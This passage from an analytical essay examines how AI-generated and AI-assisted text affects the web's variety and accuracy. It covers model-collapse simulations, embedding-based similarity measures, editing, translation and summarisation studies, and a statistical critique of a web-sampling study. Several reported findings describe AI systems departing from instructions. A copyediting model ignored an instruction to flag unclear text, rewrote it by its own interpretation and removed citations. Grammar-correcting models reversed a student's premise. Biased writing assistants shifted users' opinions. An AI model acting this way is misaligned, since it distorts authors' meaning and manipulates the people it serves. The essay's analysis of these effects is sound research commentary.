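Of 1,528 simulations with three families of models, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. Collapse didn't occur when the researchers left out articles based on the model's own answers. On the question about video games, the early answers named a wide range of titles, but by the fifth round every title appeared in either all ten answers or none. *Half-Life* was in every answer at the start and had dropped out by the tenth round, so the most popular titles at first don't always survive.

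The collapse seems to come from articles based on the model's own answers rather than from AI-generated text in general. A detector classified nearly 40 per cent of the original sources for the comparison questions as AI-generated, yet few questions had collapsed at the start. In the second round of the one-at-a-time version, the model cited 38.9 per cent of the articles based on its own answers, 9.4 per cent of the other AI-generated sources and 7.4 per cent of the human-written ones. The gap remained when Druck and Smith compared only sources with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness. They can't tell whether the model's style or its choice of content explains the gap.

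The simulation is harsher than the web. Every new article expands the model's answer to a question that the model is then asked again, and nobody else publishes anything in the meantime. Druck and Smith do not claim that such a collapse is already happening, and AI companies may have safeguards against it. In the version with a searchable pool, all the original pages remain available, so only the variety of the answers collapses. The variety of the pages would collapse too only if people kept publishing what chatbots tell them.

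Language models might reduce variety on the web without generating any of its text. Druck and Smith describe a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself. The model chose the films, but a detector would probably classify the article as human because the wording is hers. If thousands of writers did this, human-written pages could repeat nearly the same list. Removing AI-generated pages from search results would not help, and a count of AI-generated text would not measure this loss.

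### Sameness that helps readers

Uniformity is often good. If 20 pages give 20 different doses for a children's medicine, the collection is highly varied and dangerous. A model that leads publishers to give the same correct dose improves the commons while lowering its variety.

Defenders of the unit can reply that they measure variety only where there are several good answers. Jiang and colleagues separated 26,070 open-ended requests from 8,817 with a single answer, and Druck and Smith left out factual questions. This resolves the medicine example but not the minimum wage example, because people disagree about whether the minimum wage's effect on jobs is still an open question. Druck and Smith acknowledge that real consensus can be hard to distinguish from collapse. Counting variety therefore requires some of the same judgements about truth that supporters of counting AI involvement hoped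 to avoid.

### What an embedding picks up

The result can also depend on how software turns texts into numbers, called embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the similarity of two embeddings is only a modest predictor of whether two answers express the same idea. When they asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of dimensions the answers occupied in the embedding space more than tripled on one measure, from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas, as labelled by a model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. Most of the added variety may therefore have been in wording.

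Repeating the analysis with another embedding model is a useful check, and in this study the two models' results agreed. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because style may affect both models in the same way. A better test would have people judge whether pairs of texts express the same idea, then see which measure best matches their judgements. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has yet done this with current models and at the scale of current claims about homogenisation. Until someone does, a change in similarity over time is more credible than a claim that texts are too similar because they score above 0.8.

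### A changing mix of topics

Pages in a collection can become more similar on average even if pages on the same topic do not. Suppose a large archive is half gardening pages and half tax pages, with an average similarity of 0.7 between pages on the same topic and 0.1 between pages on different ones. Two random pages share a topic half the time, so the overall mean is 0.40. If gardening grows to 90 per cent of the archive and those two averages stay the same, two random pages share a topic 82 per cent of the time, and the overall mean rises to 0.59.

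Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing pages within each topic, or by giving every topic the same weight in both periods. They should still report the change in topics, because an archive that is nine-tenths gardening has lost variety in its topics. The two changes call for different responses, because more pages on tax would restore the balance of topics but wouldn't add variety to a gardening section in which every guide gives the same advice.

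### New voices

AI assistance may also add variety by making writing easier. A grower who knows an unusual method but writes only in Swedish, or finds writing hard, may publish a guide that she would not have published without a model's help. If enough people do the same, the commons could gain more variety than it loses.

An effective number can reflect such gains. Suppose only 30 of the 50 pages added to the pruning archive are generated guides to the usual method, and the other 20 are translations of growers' guides to two new methods, ten pages on each. The archive now covers 12 methods, and its effective number is 8.3, compared with 5 when all 50 pages repeated the usual advice. It is still below the original 10 because the generated guides give the usual method a much larger share of the pages than any other method. If only the translations had been added, it would be 12.

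The effect of AI-assisted writing on variety depends on where the claims come from. Wright and colleagues compared models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected significantly more of the variety in the English articles for five countries, and significantly more of the variety in the local-language articles for none. A grower who has her own guide translated into English can add something that no English page contains, while a site owner who asks a model in English about her region will more likely get what English pages already say.

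## Are AI editing, translation and summarisation harmless?

So far, the Swedish grower's machine-translated guide and the gardener's page, which a model tightened, have been examples of pages that a count of AI involvement wrongly includes. That criticism assumes that editing, translation and summarisation do little damage. If so, the count badly overstates the harm to the commons. But if edits often change what writers mean, or if machine translations make the few good pages in a small language hard to find, the count is closer to the actual harm than its critics think.

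Whether AI assistance is harmful depends largely on what would have happened without it. A scientist may get a worse text from a model than from a professional editor, but if she can't afford an editor, the alternative is her own rougher draft, or perhaps not publishing at all.

### What second-language writers gain

English dominates academic publishing, and writing in a second language is slow and expensive. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which scientists with English as a second language spent 30 to 51 per cent more time writing a paper than native speakers did. Among early-career researchers in Colombia, 59 per cent had paid for editing, and premium editing cost nearly half their average salary.

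*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what happens when such writers get a language model. The researchers examined 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online before peer review) in three archives up to June 2024. They compared scientists whose abstracts began to show signs of AI use with similar scientists whose abstracts did not. Adopting AI was associated with a rise in output of 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. The rise was between 43 and 89 per cent for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24 and 46 per cent for scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

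One would expect this pattern if models mainly save people the labour of writing in a foreign language, but the study can't prove that they do. The researchers guessed native languages from names and institutions, and their method doesn't distinguish a polished draft from a generated one. They could also date a scientist's first use of AI only by a paper she submitted, so a productive spell might explain both that paper and the ones that followed. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that AI-assisted papers more often have first authors from countries where English is not the main language. It also warns that the best-equipped institutions may gain most.

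Some of the harm falls on readers, who used to be able to treat polished prose as weak evidence of careful work. Among AI-assisted papers, it is now weak evidence of the opposite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on famous names and institutions instead, which would hurt many of the scientists whom the models had helped.

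None of the four units measures this loss well, because a paper can be true, original and carefully revised and still make polished writing less informative for everyone else.

### Correcting errors and rewriting sentences

"Editing" can mean correcting errors or rewriting for fluency. Suppose the gardener writes, "My oldest tree need pruning in winter, when it sleep." A minimal edit gives "My oldest tree needs pruning in winter, when it sleeps." A fluency edit might give "Older apple trees are best pruned during winter dormancy." The second version is smoother, but it turns an observation about one tree into a general rule.

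*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) defines minimal-edit correction as correcting only what is clearly wrong. The standard tests for it penalise a wrong change more than a missed error. Suppose a page has 20 errors. One program makes 12 changes, all correct. Another corrects 18 errors but also alters 30 phrases that were fine. The second program corrects 90 per cent of the errors, compared with 60 per cent for the first, but only 37.5 per cent of its changes were needed.

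Language models tend to change more than a grammar correction requires. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes them as good at fluency editing but poor at leaving correct text alone. It proposes generating several corrections of the same sentence and keeping only the changes that enough of them share. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that the wording of the request alone can shift a model between minimal correction and fluency editing, and tries to limit overcorrection by giving more precise instructions and submitting sentences in batches. Engineers are evidently still working on the problem, so a writer who asks only for a grammar check can't assume that the model will leave her correct sentences unchanged.

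August and colleagues compared a version of GPT-4o with a professional copyeditor on eight paragraphs by Ugandan researchers. They asked the model to improve readability as well as correct errors.

| | GPT-4o | Human copyeditor |
|---|---|---|
| Changes for readability | 83 | 21 |
| Changes that improved the text | 51 (61%) | 19 (90%) |
| Changes that made it worse | 12 (14%) | 1 (5%) |
| Unclear passages flagged for the author | 0 | 7 |

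The model had a much lower success rate than the copyeditor, but it made more than twice as many improvements. An author who rejected the model's bad changes would end up with a more readable text than the copyeditor's for almost no money, though reviewing the changes would take her time. If she accepted every change, 12 passages would be worse than before.

The last row is more worrying. August and colleagues had told the model to leave unclear text alone and say that it was unclear. The model never did so, and the researchers observe that it revised such text according to its own interpretation. It also removed ten pieces of key information from one paper, including citations. A checker would notice a missing citation only if she counted unsupported claims as errors, not just proven falsehoods. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the percentages, which are only rough guides because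 the study used eight paragraphs, one older model and a copyeditor from the researchers' own training programme.

### Whether the meaning survives

Two studies of how newer models change finished human writing seem to contradict each other. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models consistently change what writers mean. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) concludes that they change the style and largely keep the content.

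Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with expert feedback on each essay and the student's own revision. They gave three models the original essays and the feedback, with instructions ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only. In embedding space, the students' revisions moved the essays a short way in varied directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and raised the share of adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent, changes that correcting grammar doesn't require.

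In one case, a student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A model told to correct the grammar reversed the premise, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed, and removed the "perhaps".

Some of the feedback concerned content, so it could have prompted a model to alter claims. But the researchers found larger changes when they withheld the feedback, so it probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. A more important weakness is that they give examples of changed conclusions but don't report how often these occur. The frequency matters because a grammar-checking service would be useless if it reversed a conclusion in one check out of five, but only a nuisance if it did so in one out of 100.

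Van Nuenen had three models rewrite 300 personal stories, with instructions to improve the story, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, or just to rewrite it. All three models shifted 13 features of style in the same direction. They used fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and small grammatical words, and their vocabulary was more varied, with longer words. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32 per cent. It did more to limit added flourishes than to prevent the loss of contractions and first-person words.

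The result agrees with *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, where editing by three other models had its largest effect on the proportion of content words. On average, van Nuenen's rewritten stories used a more varied vocabulary than the originals, but as a group they became more alike. A reader who judged them one at a time could easily mistake this loss of variety across the group for an improvement.

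Van Nuenen reports an average content similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites, against 0.22 for random pairs. This doesn't refute Abdulhai and colleagues. Both studies measured meaning with the same embedding model (Abdulhai and colleagues also tried others), but embeddings can't settle the disagreement because they respond to wording as well as ideas. Two sentences with opposite meanings can have very similar embeddings. Neither study listed the claims in each original and checked whether the rewrite kept them, as fact-checkers check claims against sources, which would be necessary to find out how often editing changes meaning.

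For now, I would treat correction and rewriting differently. Correcting errors is close to harmless if the program shows each change and the author checks it, because she knows what she meant and needs no outside source. Rewriting is riskier because it makes writing measurably less varied, even when the author approves the result. It can also change "may" to "does", and the writers who gain most from a rewrite are often the least able to notice, because they are working in a language they read less well than their own.

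### Suggestions that arrive while someone is writing

Some writing tools suggest the next few words before the writer has decided on them. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short English texts about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email requesting leave. The researchers randomly chose who received suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions cut the average time per task by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans.

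The suggestions also made Indian and American writing more alike. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6 per cent of the time on texts written without suggestions and 83.5 per cent on texts written with them. On the emails, which contain few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, when guessing "Indian" every time would have scored about 55. Indians who used suggestions wrote more like unaided Americans, while Americans moved less towards Indian writing, though both effects were small.

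Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. The texts suggest another reason. One participant writing without suggestions described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Lakshmi, earthen lamps, and four days of sweets and firecrackers. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second text is false, but it could describe almost any festival.

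The experiment probably overstates what happens on the web. Its crowdworkers received a fixed fee for writing at least 50 words, so they had more reason to accept the model's suggestions and finish quickly than someone writing about Diwali for her own site. The suggestions also supplied 53 per cent of the characters in the average Indian text, so many of these texts are closer to AI-generated than to AI-assisted.

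AI writing suggestions may also affect the writer's opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about social issues with an assistant that the researchers had deliberately biased. The attitudes they later reported moved towards the assistant's. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that the interface draws writers' attention to each suggestion just as they are forming an idea, and that they then develop the idea from the suggestion, but its evidence doesn't establish cause. The two experiments do, but only for a deliberately biased assistant. They show that a company could shift users' attitudes this way, but not whether ordinary autocomplete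 does.

Heavy use of a chatbot may instead make people's writing more neutral. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. People who had a model generate much of their essay took a neutral position 68.9 per cent more often than people without access to one. However, the researchers randomly assigned only access to the model. People chose how much to use it, so those without strong views may have been more willing to let it write. Those who used it only lightly wrote essays similar to the control group's, which is reassuring about modest assistance.

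Lost variety is the only one of the four units that covers a shift in viewpoint. The writer accepted every suggestion, so the text doesn't count as unrevised, and an opinion about the death penalty isn't a false statement. She may sincerely hold the opinion by the time she publishes it.

### Translation and the size of a language

The best case for machine translation is a reader who can find no page in her own language about a child's fever. An imperfect translation can help her more than any number of excellent pages in English. A count of AI involvement records the translated page but not what was available before.

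The best-known evidence on the other side is *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used pages that Common Crawl collected between December 2017 and February 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another, so "hello" and its Spanish and Portuguese equivalents would form one group.

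| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Estimated translation quality | Conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Among sentences for which the researchers found at least one translation, 57.1 per cent existed in three or more languages. This is the sum of the last three rows in the third column. Many people have taken it to mean that 57 per cent of the web is AI-generated, but the calculation excludes sentences without a translation, which are most of the web. Only 9.4 per cent of English sentences and 17.5 per cent of French ones had a translation.

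Suppose a small web has 1,000 sentences, of which 100 have a translation and 57 exist in at least three languages. Sentences in three or more languages make up 5.7 per cent of this web, but the popular version of the statistic would call 57 per cent of it AI-generated. Even 5.7 per cent overstates the machine output, because each group of a sentence and its translations normally includes an original that a person wrote, and people may have translated some of the rest. The share also depends on whether we count groups or sentences. Only 37.5 per cent of the groups cover three or more languages, but they contain 57.1 per cent of the sentences that have a translation, because each of these groups is larger.

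Translation quality falls as the number of languages a sentence appears in rises, as one would expect if machines translated most of the sentences that appear in many languages. The content also changes. When the researchers looked up 100 short sentences of conversation and opinion from among those in the most languages, the vast majority came from low-quality articles, such as six tips for new boat owners. These articles seemed to originate in English, probably to earn advertising revenue, and were then translated into many languages at once. The quality scores come from software and cover only major languages, so they don't measure how badly speakers of small languages fare.

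Small languages probably fare worse. A translated sentence appeared in an average of four languages when it came from the ten languages with the most data, and 8.6 when it came from the ten with the least. The researchers infer that machine translation makes up a large part of the text online in such languages. The builders of another collection told them that most of the translated text collected in small languages could be filtered out with simple rules for removing the output of common translation plug-ins. These plug-ins translate a whole site automatically, so their output is very likely unrevised.

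The same act therefore affects some languages much more than others. If an advertiser adds 10,000 translated articles to a language with 100 million pages, they make up 0.01 per cent of the total, but in a language with 20,000 pages they make up a third. The smaller language also has fewer people to correct them. Thompson and colleagues warn that models trained on this text may become less fluent in the language. Keeping the older human-written text protects against this only if there was enough of it.

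Translation software has improved a great deal since those pages went online, so new translations into major languages are probably much better. Improvement is less certain for small languages, because developers have less good text to train on. Better software also doesn't change what advertisers choose to translate.

A reader can often avoid these problems by translating a page in her own browser. She knows it is a machine translation, can compare it with the original, and can translate it again when the software improves. When a publisher posts the translation instead, its mistakes stay online and a search engine may present it as an ordinary page. Posting a translation is easiest to justify when readers would never have found the original and someone fluent in the language has checked the passages where a mistake could hurt people.

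Counting unrevised AI output measures the harm from mass translation well, because it includes the text a translation plug-in produces and excludes a leaflet that a nurse has corrected. Counting false statements works less well. It includes a mistranslated dose but misses a sentence too garbled to be true or false, so the web text in a language could be full of such sentences and still have a low rate of false statements.

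### Summaries that lose the conditions

A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes for a 10,000-word report and just over a minute for a 300-word summary. Many people will read the summary or nothing. The risk is that the summary leaves out conditions and doubts, which are often the easiest words to cut. For example, "Prune in late winter, except for trees trained against a wall" could be shortened to "Prune in late winter."

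That shortened advice would probably pass a fact-check, since most sources agree with it. But it is a poor summary of the guide, and it misleads a reader whose tree grows against a wall. Checking a summary therefore means comparing it with both the facts and the original. A summary can spread a falsehood by faithfully repeating a false article, and it can also be true but attribute to an author something she never claimed. An ordinary count of false statements covers only the comparison with the facts, unless the summary is explicitly worded as a report of the author's view.

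Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested how well a position survives a similar process. They gave a model one of 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument for that position, and a fresh call to the same model read the argument and reported which of the five positions it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each combination. With ordinary instructions, none of nine models preserved the position more than 70 per cent of the time.

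| Original position | How often it survived (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

The average of 59.3 per cent gives all five positions equal weight, but strong positions nearly always survive and moderate ones seldom do. If 30 per cent of writers agreed, 30 per cent disagreed, 20 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent held each of the two strong positions, GPT-5.4 would preserve 42 per cent of positions. Telling the model to compare its work with the intended position, and allowing it more reasoning, raised the equal-weight average to 77.5 per cent.

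These figures sound worse than they are. The measure treats a slip between "agree" and "agree strongly" as harshly as a complete reversal. Two people might also fail to match on this scale, and without a similar test of people writing and reading arguments, nobody knows how much of the loss is due to AI. A comparison with human readers, on a single proposition, suggested that both writing and reading contribute to the drift. The experiment also starts with an argument that a model wrote, while a summary on the web often starts with human text. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study closer to that case, in which systems that summarised news articles frequently altered the articles' political stance.

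When models exaggerate moderate positions, a reader of many summaries will think that people disagree more strongly than they do. This does not necessarily conflict with the neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, where many users may not have specified a position, whereas the models that exaggerated were overstating a position the user had specified.

Small losses also add up when people combine these tools. A scientist may polish her abstract with one model, and others may later summarise it with a second and translate it with a third. If each step preserved her position 90 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, all three together would preserve it about 73 per cent of the time.

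### Answers that never become pages

Much of the worry about AI summaries concerns the answers that chatbots and search engines give people. One user sees each answer, and it normally isn't published on the web. If half of an assistant's answers about the news contained an error, that would not mean that half of the AI-written news pages on the web did.

The types of error in summaries that assistants write for users carry over to published summaries better than the error rate does. If a model drops conditions when it summarises an article for a user, it will probably drop them when a site owner asks for the same summary and posts it unread. The rate can be lower if an editor checks the summary and removes the mistake before publication, or higher if a content farm chooses sensational articles that are harder to summarise fairly. An assistant also has to find its sources first, so some of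 its errors come from searching, and a publisher who supplies the article avoids those.

Mistakes on a public page last longer and reach more people than mistakes in an assistant's reply to one user. That user can at least ask again, but a wrong summary on a page may mislead thousands of readers, and other assistants may retrieve it when they answer questions.

### When each use is harmless

The table gives a rough judgement for each use. The conditions matter more as the stakes rise. For example, losing an exception does much more harm in advice about medicines than in a film review.

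| Use | Mostly harmless when | Main harm otherwise | Unit that best registers the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | The author sees and understands each change | Altered claims and lost citations | False statements, including unsupported ones |
| Rewriting | Personal style matters little and the author can judge the new wording | Similar prose and overstated claims | Lost variety, and sometimes false statements |
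| Suggestions while writing | The text is routine | Generic detail and borrowed opinions | Lost variety |
| Translation | Someone fluent checks it, or the language is large and the stakes are low | Poor pages that outnumber good ones | Unrevised generation |
| Summary | Someone compares it with the original, which readers can also open | Missing conditions and exaggerated positions | False statements, if checkers also read the original |

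The claim that these uses are mostly harmless is therefore strongest for grammar correction and weakest for unchecked translation into small languages. Rewriting harms style, and it has not been shown to preserve accuracy. Counting every AI-involved page as damage greatly overstates the harm in English, where most readers can find plenty of other pages and many writers can check their own text. In a language with 20,000 pages, the same count might be roughly right.

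Detectors find some of these uses better than others. They tend to overlook light grammar correction, so the most harmless use inflates the count less than one might fear, but they do catch heavier polishing. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, discuss an experiment in which a detector classified at least 97 per cent of scientists' original letters as human, then flagged 75 to 85 per cent of the letters as AI-generated after ChatGPT had polished them. For many small languages, where unchecked translation probably does the most damage, researchers have no data to test whether their detectors work.

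## Do the measures rise together, and can they be combined?

If false statements and sameness always increased with AI involvement, researchers could count AI-involved pages and skip the slower work of checking claims. If the measures don't rise together, researchers have to take each one separately, and someone may then want to combine them into a single score.

### Six beliefs about new websites

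Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, compared AI involvement with both error and variety. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of the web, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month from August 2022 to May 2025 (33 monthly intervals by their count). They used the earliest saved copy of each page and at most one page per website, so a content farm with 290,000 posts counts once. They used the longest paragraph to represent each page, dropped pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words, and kept only English text.

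They tested four detectors on texts of known origin and chose Pangram v3, a commercial detector that made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words. The test was small, with 20 AI-generated and 20 human texts in each length range. By mid-2025, Pangram v3 classified roughly 35 per cent of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT.

The researchers then collected six common beliefs about AI text from online discussions. They surveyed 853 American adults, asking about 300 of them about each belief, and chose a measurable feature of web pages to test each one. For each belief, they calculated the correlation between the monthly measurement and the monthly AI share. The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

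| Belief | Measurement | People who agree | Correlation with AI share | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Average similarity of embeddings | 60.9% | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False information becomes more common | Share of claims refuted | 75.1% | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 72.0% | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | 69.9% | −0.12 | 0.48 |
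| Pages get longer and emptier | How far software can compress the text | 60.7% | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | Similarity of style | 83.0% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the correlations for similarity and tone are significant. Testing six beliefs makes a false positive more likely, but both correlations would remain significant under the usual correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

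On these figures, AI involvement, the easiest of these to measure, can't stand in for the other measures. It rose along with sameness of content, but had no detectable link to false statements or sameness of style. Most people believe that all of these are getting worse, and the most widely held belief, that style is becoming more uniform, is among those the web data did not confirm. People who seldom use AI were more likely to agree with the six statements than regular users (88.3 against 76.2 per cent, excluding neutral answers).

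The survey figures for false information may be unreliable, because the published shares who agree, disagree and are neutral add up to 110 per cent. The survey asked whether people were *encountering* false information more often. A few popular pages containing false information could make that true even if the error rate among new websites stayed the same, so people may be right about their own experience.

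### A test that could miss a large rise in error

To measure error, Dolezal and colleagues had a model extract up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty paid participants from an online research service each checked claims from five articles. The error rate was the share of these claims they found to be refuted. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that these checks covered only about 250 websites.

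Those 250 articles contain at most 1,250 claims, or some 38 a month. If 5 per cent of claims are false, the standard error of a monthly rate (the typical size of its random error) is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 38) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. A month in which the true rate is 5 per cent could easily produce a measured rate of 2 or 8 per cent.

The study could easily have missed a real rise in errors over the whole period. Suppose the true error rate climbed steadily from 5 to 8 per cent as the AI share rose from zero to 35 per cent. That would require an error rate of about 13.6 per cent on AI-involved pages, nearly three times that of human pages. With 38 claims a month, the study would find a significant correlation only about one time in five. Even if the overall error rate doubled to 10 per cent, the chance would be only about even. The result is therefore compatible both with no change and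 with AI pages being much less accurate than human ones.

These calculations make the study look stronger than it is. They treat every claim as independent, although mistakes cluster on the same pages, and they don't account for the 20 per cent overlap between volunteers' assignments, which reduces the number of different articles. The volunteers also spent an average of 41 minutes on up to 25 claims, or less than two minutes a claim if they had all 25. A falsehood that takes longer to expose would probably be marked "not enough evidence", which doesn't count as an error. According to The Decoder, Dolezal told the news site 404 Media that AI might be adding claims that nobody can check.

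A direct comparison would have been much more informative for the same effort. If volunteers had checked 625 claims from AI-involved pages and 625 from other pages, error rates of 13.6 and 5 per cent would differ by more than five standard errors, a difference they would be very likely to detect even allowing for clustering. Dolezal and colleagues make this kind of comparison for similarity and tone, but for errors they report only the monthly correlation. A direct comparison would still not prove that AI caused the errors, since the two groups of pages may cover different subjects.

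In scientific papers, one kind of error, invented references, did increase along with AI involvement. Zhao and colleagues, whose audit was large enough to detect such a change, estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

Two things can also rise together without one causing the other. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to find mistakes in published papers on AI, and found that the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake had grown over time. The growth remained when the researchers checked only the first ten pages of papers from one leading conference, so longer papers don't explain it. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics and formulas. The analysis doesn't connect the mistakes to AI-assisted writing, and hurried authors or overworked referees could produce the same trend.

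### Why a third more alike does not mean a third less variety

Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-involved pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another than human pages were (average similarity of 0.0701 versus 0.0526). The effect on the whole collection is smaller because most pairs of pages include at least one human page. If 35 per cent of pages are AI-involved, 12 per cent of pairs contain two AI-involved pages, 42 per cent contain two human pages, and 46 per cent contain one of each.

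Let *p* be the AI share, *a* the average similarity between AI pages, *h* the average between human pages, and *c* the average between an AI page and a human page. The average for the whole collection is

*S* = *p*²*a* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*c* + (1 − *p*)²*h*

The paper does not appear to report *c*, although mixed pairs are the largest group. The table shows how much *c* matters when *p* is 0.35.

| Similarity between AI and human pages, *c* | Average for all pages, *S* | Change from a collection with no AI pages |
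|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0490 | −7% |
| 0.05 | 0.0536 | +2% |
| 0.06 | 0.0581 | +10% |

If *c* is below about 0.048, adding the AI pages makes the collection more varied on this measure, even though they resemble one another more than human pages do. This could happen if site owners used models mainly to write about neglected subjects. The AI pages would then form a tight cluster some distance from the other pages.

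We can also set an upper limit on how much the overall average similarity rises. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) points out that the average similarity of a large set of texts is almost exactly the squared length of their average embedding. The average embedding therefore has a length of √0.0701, or 0.265, for the AI pages and √0.0526, or 0.229, for the human pages. The similarity *c* between AI and human pages is greatest when both averages point in the same direction, and then equals 0.265 × 0.229, or about 0.061. At an AI share of 35 per cent, the overall average can therefore rise by at most 11 per cent, assuming that human pages do not change.

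The positive monthly correlation suggests that *c* is towards the upper end, if AI pages caused the increase. But a correlation of 0.47 describes only how closely two series move together. Similarity could have risen by 1 per cent or by 10 per cent and produced the same correlation.

Tone is measured on single pages rather than pairs, so its average can be calculated without an unknown quantity like *c*. The average positive score was 0.704 for AI-involved pages and 0.340 for the others. A mix of 35 per cent AI-involved pages and 65 per cent others averages 0.467, which is 37 per cent higher than the average without AI-involved pages. This rise may not be a harm. Some business websites, such as a plumber's, are cheerful with or without AI, and if businesses use models more than other publishers do, part of the difference comes from who is writing.

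### What else changed over the same months

Any two things that grow over the same three years will be correlated. If the Internet Archive had begun to find more online shops in 2024, for example, average similarity could have risen because shops resemble one another, and the AI share could have risen because shops often use language models. The reported *p*-values are also calculated as if each month were independent evidence, although neighbouring months tend to be alike. A stricter test would check whether similarity rises most in the months when the AI share rises most, or compare kinds of website that adopted AI at different speeds.

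Text length is a less obvious influence on similarity scores. Liu and Shu re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had reported that conservative users' comments on two Reddit forums became more alike after late 2022. They took 20,000 long comments and cut each to 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 150. The average similarity of the same comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, a rise eight times as large as the change reported in the earlier study. They then replaced every comment in the data with a random one of about the same length. This placebo has no connection with politics or the date, but it reproduced 81 per cent of the reported difference between conservative and liberal users.

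The same thing happened on two technical question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. Answers seemed to become much more alike after ChatGPT's release, but they had also become longer, and the placebo reproduced the whole effect.

This problem is less of a risk for Dolezal and colleagues, because they used an embedding model trained to compare sentences, and the worst results came from a model without that training. But the training doesn't always prevent the problem. Liu and Shu tested two sentence-trained models, and length hardly affected one, while the other's average similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the comments got longer. If new web pages grew longer or shorter as AI spread, length could account for some of the 0.47. The placebo reuses embeddings that researchers already have, so running it on the Internet Archive sample would take little extra computation.

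Controlled experiments are much more reliable because they assign AI help at random. Liu and Shu reanalysed the short stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and found that stories written with one AI idea were more alike under all three embedding models. The evidence that AI help can reduce variety is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has already done so across the web.

### Content and style can part ways

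The result on style is harder to interpret because Dolezal and colleagues describe the measure in two ways. In their results, it is the average similarity of "writing style embeddings". In their methods, it is the overlap between the sets of three-character sequences, such as "the" or "ing", in the first 2,000 characters of each page. The overlap between two pages is the number of sequences in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

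If the second description is correct, the measure is a weak one. It records whether a sequence occurs but not how often, so a page with one em dash looks the same as a page with thirty. It also depends on subject, since two pages about apple trees will share "app" and "ppl" whatever their style. And a short page has fewer sequences than a long one, which lowers the overlap between them even if the same person wrote both. (The paper also defines its compression measure in two opposite ways, but with a correlation of −0.02 this hardly matters.)

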